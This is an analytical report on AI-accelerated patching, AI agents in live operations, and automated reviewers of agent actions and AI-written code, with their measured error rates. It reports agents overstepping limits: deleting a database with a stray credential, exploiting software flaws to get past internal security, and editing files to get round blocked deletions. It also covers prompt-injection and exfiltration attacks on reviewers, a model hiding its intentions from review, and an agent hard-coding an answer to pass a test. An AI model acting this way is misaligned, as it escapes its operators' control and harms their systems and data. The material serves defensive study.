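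Many people blamed patches, the updates that repair security flaws, which had grown in number. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys showing that Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. AI tools had made such flaws much quicker to find. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

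The evidence that patches caused particular outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same, but relied on anonymous sources. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) overstates that report by presenting it as an admission. The unsigned fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) errs in the other direction by treating the official explanations as contradicting the report. JPMorgan Chase, for example, had a software bug, and a patch can introduce or expose a bug.

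The best evidence about the banks came later, on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time AI cybersecurity patching was behind recent banking glitches (Betz 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan has access to the facts, at least at his own bank, but his statement is not a technical account of any one failure.

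The flight stoppage may have been unrelated to patches. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of two sites that the regulator linked to the problem. On 1 December, CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) reported that the regulator's main telecommunications contractor said it now knew the cause.

The table omits the bank and NSA outages because nobody has published what tests the patches received. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the full cycle of tests. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems it touches. If they are right, tests were missing and human approval was weak. The federal board that might have investigated has had no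 members since January 2025.

When a bank applies more patches and tests each one less, the two changes multiply the number of harmful patches that get through. For example, if it goes from 100 patches a month to 500, and its shortened tests miss 20% of the harmful ones instead of 10%, ten times as many will get through, provided the share of harmful patches stays the same. The count of Microsoft's flaws overstates the growth in changes, though, because one update can repair many flaws.

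Waiting is also risky, because attackers can exploit a flaw once they know about it. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, about one in 73. That suggests most patches could have waited for full testing, but a bank does not know in advance which flaws attackers will choose. It could reserve the fast route for flaws already under attack and for systems that outsiders can reach.

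### Agents and human operators compared

A single command can do great harm, as Facebook's outage showed, whether a person or an agent issues it. An agent's speed matters mostly in the steps before that command. A person who had to find a key, read about what it could do and type in a deletion would have several chances to notice a mistake, and a colleague passing by might notice it too. An agent can complete all these steps before anyone looks at the screen.

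Agents also increase the number of changes that need checking. Meiklejohn has used them to release thousands of edits to his app, far more than one developer could write alone. His tests therefore have to handle the same growth in volume that Romano warned of at Meta.

In practice, an agent can use any key it finds on its operator's computer, even if its own privileges are narrower than the operator's. PocketOS had left the token in a file, where it did no harm as long as it was used only for domains. An employee would probably not have searched unrelated files for a key to delete storage. Operators therefore have to assume that an agent may use any credential it can read.

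Abdelwahab also argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make matters worse. The PocketOS agent fits this description, but Abdelwahab offers no measurements, and Railway has an interest in drawing attention to the agent's conduct. He overstates how readily people stop, since engineers at Facebook and Microsoft have also overridden correct refusals. The difference is partly that a person needs time to work around a refusal and may have to explain it to a manager, while an agent can try another route within seconds.

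### Should agents respond to outages?

Boris Tane, an engineer who founded a company on the idea, wants AI agents to respond first when a live system fails. The agent would investigate the alarm, repair what it could and call a person only for new kinds of failure, with the evidence already gathered. Large outages give his proposal some support. Rogers' technicians took about 14 hours to find the faulty change in 2022, and an agent that could compare every recent change with the symptoms might have found it much sooner.

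In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents that respond to outages to work in many cases and fail badly in some. He treats such an agent as an automatic control system. It needs to be complex to handle many different faults, but that complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of unexpected behaviour by automation contributing to disaster.

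Hochstein adds that agents pursue goals in ways people would not. He cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and at the AI company Hugging Face. He writes that the agents exploited unknown software flaws to get past internal security and finish a task, which would seem unreasonable if a colleague did it. He does not expect better models to solve this, because a more capable agent may be even harder to predict.

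He fears an incident that begins with a fault too difficult for the agents, who try to repair it anyway and make it worse. People who then join in have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

Hochstein is predicting such an outage and does not claim that one has happened. The PocketOS deletion fits part of the pattern because the agent turned a small credential problem into the loss of a database. But the agent then stopped, and people dealt with a single known action. The weak point in Tane's plan is that the agent has to recognise when a problem is beyond it. If it mistakes a new fault for a familiar one, it will not call anybody.

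An operator can get much of the benefit by letting the agent read logs and suggest a cause while a person makes the repair. This is slower than an automatic fix, which matters most when an outage is spreading. If the agent needs permission to make changes, software outside its control could withdraw that permission and call an engineer after, for example, two failed repairs. This rule would sometimes stop an agent whose third attempt would have worked.

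## Automated reviewers of AI agents' actions: measured error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents with an action reviewer, called auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Both companies have measured how often their reviewers are wrong, which is hard to estimate from the known cases of damage by AI agents. The results depend heavily on which actions are tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode approved 17% of the harmful actions in its test, and a month later outside researchers reported that it approved 81% of those in theirs.

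### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

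A high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of requests for a single action, which is weak evidence because a user may reject a plan for being bad engineering. The users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python", even though such a command can do almost anything.

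*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites studies that found the same pattern with older kinds of warning. People paid less attention to a warning as it recurred, and often did not understand the request.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with review by a second AI model, but many actions skip that review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model doesn't review file reads and searches, or actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. It also doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. It reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as the one for "python", because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

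The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the model looks at the same material again and reasons at length before it decides. The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false blocks but adds some false approvals.

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and tries to delete them. Listing them is harmless, but the reviewer should reject the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

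The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the commands' output, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions (prompt injection). When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest false approvals, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

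Because this material is hidden, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked that name up or invented it. Anthropic has since begun to give the reviewer some facts from a source the agent does not control. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for any and reports the result to the reviewer.

After a denial, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user. It originally ended unattended runs at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working and can propose alternatives, but the blocked action still does not run.

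### How Auto-review decides

Codex starts in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. The agent can work inside it without review. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as downloading a file, and under Auto-review a separate agent answers in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

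OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic does, including the agent's messages to the user and the results of its commands, though not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up but seldom does. With this material it could confirm that "abc123" was a real job, but a persuasive agent or a hostile web page could also mislead it more easily. Hiding the material worked better in Anthropic's own comparison, but that was a small test of one company's reviewer.

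Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The second limit covers an agent that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then examines the action again, with the user's approval included in its input.

### The first results

In March 2026 Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions:

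| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary actions | False approvals, 52 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevented about 810 false blocks per 10,000 actions but let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic evidently judged that users would not tolerate a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out of the company.

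The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. The true rate for actions of this kind could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% because the sample is so small. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The studies of configuration tests similarly left out unexplained failures.

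In most of the false approvals Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent began to overwrite the code's shared history. The reviewer saw that this was destructive but took the user's request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

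This differs from the false approvals at CrowdStrike and Microsoft, where the checks had no sign of danger. Deleting a database may be what the user wants, so a reviewer has to judge both what the command does and what the user meant. Anthropic's current rules make the second judgement stricter by requiring a user who wants to clear a block to name the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" does not clear a block on overwriting shared history, because it doesn't name the branch.

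OpenAI's figures from April 2026 look better, but they measure agreement with users' approvals. In a sample of the company's own traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. The other 0.9% are false blocks only if the users were right, and some may have been bad requests that a tired user carelessly approved.

Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and wrongly approved the other 9.7%. This does not show that it is more accurate than auto mode, because the two companies used different test sets and invented cases can be easier to recognize than real ones. Auto-review also denied 99.3% of invented prompt-injection attacks that tried to run hostile code or steal data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the extra misses were not serious and that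 the researchers often agreed with the reviewer. But deletion is the category that matters most to an operator worried about live databases.

### Tests by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written to make the user's aim clear but leave the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful ones.

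This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer did not check. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded its existence, which had the same effect. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions had a similar gap. Even among the 160 actions it did examine, the reviewer approved 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

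Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. That is fair, but it means that neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode. An operator whose engineers give precise instructions may see a miss rate close to Anthropic's, or one nearer to Ji's if they type requests like "tidy up the old servers". Both tests also used the reviewer of early 2026, which ran on an older model than today's.

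A reviewer can fully understand the request and still not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, which may be only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

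Their system, Caper, finds out by running the command. It works in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted.
3. It gives an AI reviewer a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stand. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

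Wu and colleagues compared Caper with the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the same command ran a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode's reviewer and in 6.9% with Caper. False blocks on the harmless tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0% with Caper. On a separate set of 682 varied tasks, the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

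The researchers designed the 102 dangerous tasks around the weakness that Caper fixes, so the smaller improvement on the varied tasks is probably a better guide to ordinary use. They also ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the scores are not for the product Anthropic sells. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable because both used the same models.

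Another result shows why a trial run helps. Having a model predict a command's effects prevented as much harm as observing them, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when the effects were observed. If a reviewer doesn't know what a tool will do, it can be safe only by refusing it. CrowdStrike's trials of new rules and Microsoft's Food Taster also replace assumptions with observation. However, Caper can undo only what happens inside its own environment. A command that tells a hosting company to delete a database takes effect outside that environment, so Caper could at best intercept the request and report that the agent had tried to send it.

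### Auto mode against 1,053 people

Anthropic compared auto mode with the people it replaces. Through a research firm, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour the firm was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

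The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped six that auto mode approved. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
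| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both auto mode and the testers would have let 110 dangerous commands through. If they had made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be 910 × 116 ÷ 1,053, or about 100. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it approved, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognize. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, one or two of them could account for the difference.

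Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone. Shared mistakes explain only a small part of why the gain was so small. Even with independent errors, the pair would have stopped only about 90.5%, because a tester who stops one dangerous command in seven adds little to any other check.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in any of these studies. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

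The setting may account for some of the rest. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not refuse everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, include a denial.

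Anthropic designed the experiment, sells the product and published the result in an announcement that the product would become the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest bias to explain, but an independent replication would be useful, especially one with developers working on their own systems.

### Would experts do better?

The experiment compares auto mode with a person clicking through prompts, not with an engineer examining a single change to a system she knows well. Anthropic had made this distinction in March, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for careful experts. If an expert caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode approved, the two together would stop about 94%.

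Experts do not always judge independently, though. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a trial at Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts studied a dataset with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they were later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

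The analysts made no error by agreeing, since both options were defensible, and choosing a statistical method is not much like approving a command. But an engineer who learns about a proposed change mainly from the agent's description may be in a similar position. Anthropic therefore hides that description from its automated reviewer, while a human reviewer normally reads it.

### Harm in real sessions

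Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

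These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so the difference could come from how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions, 24, and all of them were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that auto mode blocked, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

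Users also chose their own mode, and cautious ones may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. In "manual" sessions, a person didn't necessarily see every action, because many users had clicked "don't ask again". The figures are consistent with the experiment and contain no evidence that auto mode made real work more dangerous, but they can't show that it cut serious harm by more than half.

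On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In current versions, new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless the user or the organization has chosen otherwise. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other apps.

### Deliberate attacks

A reviewer's error rate on honest mistakes doesn't predict its error rate against an attacker who looks for its weak points. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect a reviewer of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. They add that such a reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked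 auto mode for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The ten repeats of a scenario are not independent trials, so the result for Claude effectively rests on 72 cases and is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19% succeeded against OpenAI's model without it.

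### Sandbox or reviewer?

When auto mode first appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection, because they may give different answers to the same question. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to limit access to files and network connections. After the August results, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he noted the 11% it had missed, asked for more independent confirmation, and still preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm.

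The companies reply that users abandon a sandbox if it is too strict. Someone has to configure it for each new task, and much useful work needs network access. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who grew frustrated with Codex's limits and switched to a mode without them. This is a serious argument for having a reviewer, since a sandbox protects nobody once users turn it off, but it does not show that a reviewer can replace the sandbox.

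Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes relying on an AI reviewer alone. OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox and uses the reviewer only for actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic's optional sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and the company acknowledges that protection by AI models can't stand alone. In one of its internal exercises, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions. The resulting data theft appeared to have the user's consent, so a reviewer that checks for consent had no reason to block it. Only a fixed limit on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

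Fixed limits can also be wrong. Another Anthropic product, Cowork, ran its agent in a sandbox that allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs that traffic to work. An outsider showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to a stranger's account on those servers. The sandbox enforced its rule correctly, but the rule allowed more than its designers had realized, as Railway's tokens did at PocketOS.

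On live systems, an agent's task limits the choice between a sandbox and a reviewer. An agent that only investigates faults can have read-only access, so a reviewer's error can't lead to a deletion. But an agent that maintains a database must be able to change it, and a sandbox that permits changes would allow disastrous deletions as well as sensible ones. Preventing the disastrous ones therefore always depends partly on a human or automated reviewer.

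Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar practice at Nuro, a self-driving-vehicle company. Engineers there use auto mode for most work but forbid the most dangerous commands, and one engineer switches back to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

The advice is hard to reconcile with the experiment unless the person reviews differently from the testers, who missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Asking people less often would reduce fatigue but wouldn't help them judge a command whose effects they can't foresee. A reviewer of a database change needs to know which database it will alter, how many rows it will delete and whether a separate backup exists. The reviewer should get those facts from the system, not from the agent proposing the change.

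## Automated approval of AI-written code

Automated approval has a better chance of working on new code than on commands, because new code can wait while tests run and a reviewer reads it. An action reviewer has to judge a command moments before it runs. The strongest evidence that automated code approval can work comes from Meta, whose audit tool failed to stop a disastrous command in 2021. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes and merges them into the company's code without a human reviewer.

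Meta built RADAR because human reviewers could not keep up with the volume of code changes. Over a year, the amount of code per human-submitted change roughly doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by half. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR's requirements depend on where a change came from:

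| Source of the change | Condition for entry | Risk-score limit | Does AI review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, rule-based edit | People approved the rule once | None | No |
| An edit that a language model adapts to each file | People approved the set-up | Set for each source | Yes |
| An AI agent following a runbook | Clean 60-day record, daily cap | Safest 50% if on an approved list, otherwise safest 20% | Yes |
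| A person | Eligible author and files | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

A runbook is a standing set of instructions for an AI agent. Suppose an engineer has written one that tells the agent to delete code that nothing uses any more. The agent makes a change in a sandbox and submits it, and RADAR then works through these steps:

1. It looks at the runbook's last 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes. It must also have merged enough changes for the record to mean something.
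2. It checks that the runbook has not reached its daily cap, which can be anywhere from 10 to 2,000 changes.
3. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law.
4. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes.
5. A language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of dead code, and signs of risk, such as a security hole. It approves only if it finds no risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
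6. The change must pass automated tests and similar checks that follow fixed rules.
7. The change waits for a set time, in case a person wants to reject it, and then RADAR merges it.

A change that fails a step goes to a human reviewer. Departments can adjust the thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for changes made by bots and relies on the AI review.

The 60-day record is better evidence than the successful phases that lowered the risk rating at Rogers, because a runbook repeats one kind of edit. But even if a runbook has merged 1,000 changes without an incident, up to 0.3% of its changes could be harmful, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a cap of 10 changes a day would allow up to about one incident a month, and a cap of 2,000 would allow up to six a day. Meta therefore reserves the high caps for runbooks with established records.

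### What the incident rates measure

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study, handling up to 25,000 in a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to do harm, so these ratios do not measure how well it catches faults. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score's accuracy with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 1,000 of a million changes would cause an incident. The 100,000 flagged changes would include 600 of them (0.6%), and the other 900,000 would include 400 (0.04%). Even with no blocking or review, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. RADAR is usually much more selective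 than this, so selection alone could explain a large part of the fiftyfold difference.

The expected number of false approvals is N × p × m. The fault rate p is clearly low for the changes RADAR handles, but RADAR's miss rate m remains unknown. Meta could estimate m by planting faulty changes among the eligible ones. It could also randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a person to test whether RADAR does better than human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use random assignment. They add that engineers may fix some faults without recording an incident, and may revert some changes only as a precaution.

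The rates are also shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 it did not merge. If every incident and revert came from a merged change, dividing by merged changes alone would raise one fiftieth to about one thirty-first, and one third to just over half. Experts examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion supports Meta's decision to remove people from these reviews, though they reached it in hindsight.

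A company deciding what to merge automatically has little reason to care whether a low incident rate comes from careful selection or good review. Meta's results are strong evidence that a company can identify a large class of changes and merge them safely without a human reviewer, but they provide little evidence of how the same AI reviewer would perform on the changes that RADAR now sends to people.

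### Relaxing the threshold

Meta later relaxed RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and they conclude that the wider limit increased approvals without making the system less safe. But they do not give the approval rate under the old limit or separate incident rates under each limit, and the ratios of one third and one fiftieth cover the whole study.

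An overall ratio can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose changes in the safest quarter cause 1 incident per 100,000 and those in the next quarter cause 5. If RADAR has handled 400,000 changes from the safest quarter and 100,000 from the next, those changes have caused 9 incidents, or 1.8 per 100,000. If all other changes cause 90 per 100,000, RADAR's rate is still one fiftieth of theirs, even though the newly admitted changes are five times as risky as the old ones. Adams and colleagues also note that Meta may have changed the AI models, the validation rules or the mix of sources at about the same time.

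RADAR reportedly cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that changes with human reviewers took several times as long to close.

### Does an AI reviewer miss what an AI author misses?

RADAR often uses one language model to review what another has written, so the two may share blind spots.

This arrangement is already common on GitHub, the largest public host of code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written changes that an AI had reviewed. In about five out of six cases, the author and a reviewer were the same product. Three of the four products they compared left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own changes than on other products' changes. These averages are weak evidence that AI reviewers are not lenient towards their own work,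 because a few changes with very many comments account for most of the gap. A comment also need not identify a real bug, and a reviewer leaves no comment on a bug it misses. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say that they cannot identify shared blind spots from their data, partly because one product may run several models.

OpenAI has studied code review in which the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that the reviewer in Codex comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely. Authors altered their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes by people. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. These figures don't measure how many problems the reviewer missed.

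In a separate test using known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and the less computation it was allowed, the faster its results on AI-written code got worse. This is a hint of blind spots shared by AI coders and AI reviewers, but the test would understate them because it included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found, which left out any that AI reviewers had always missed.

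OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. That is sensible when a person reads the comments and makes the final decision. If a company merges every change that receives no comment, the same setting lets more faulty changes through. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Meta's reviewer instead sends a change to a person at any sign of risk.

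### Would a different model help?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both err, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research, which used different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

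Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agents, 87 of 158 (55%) did, so using another agent helped only a little.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and tutorials. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better a reviewer than the original model.

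In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it mattered which model did the reviewing. The reviewer read another model's solution to a contest problem and could rewrite it, but could not run it. The table shows how many of the final programs were correct:

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
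| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes when it looked at them again, so an author and reviewer that use the same model don't share every blind spot. When it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. If the reviewer could only accept or reject code, as at an approval gate, misjudgements like those 13 would block correct programs.

### How many faulty changes AI reviewers accept

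Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix real problems in Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Claude could read the whole project and run its own tests, but it still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes at its high effort setting and 37 at low effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones.

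The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 misses, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting the change could have been reasonable. Shen works for a company that makes this kind of reviewer, which makes the unflattering result more believable. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, about one in eleven of the changes that Opus accepts at high effort would still be wrong. That reduction is useful but far from enough to justify merging the changes unread.

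The study also found signs that the models share blind spots. Opus and two smaller Claude models all accepted three additional changes at every effort setting, and two of the three were wrong. Opus seems to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. It accepted 71% of wrong changes when a memorized fix appeared to have determined its verdict and 46% otherwise, though harder problems could also explain the difference.

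Error rates are very different on other tasks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed code for designing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A company therefore needs to test a reviewer on its own kind of code, and to count the correct code it rejects as well as the faulty code it misses.

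### Agents that pass the test and miss the point

Reviewers and tests can also fail if the code's author aims to pass them instead of doing the job. Suppose an AI agent is told to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but one test wrongly counts 7 as non-prime. A correct program would fail that test. The agent can report the error, or it can pass every test by adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 7 alone.

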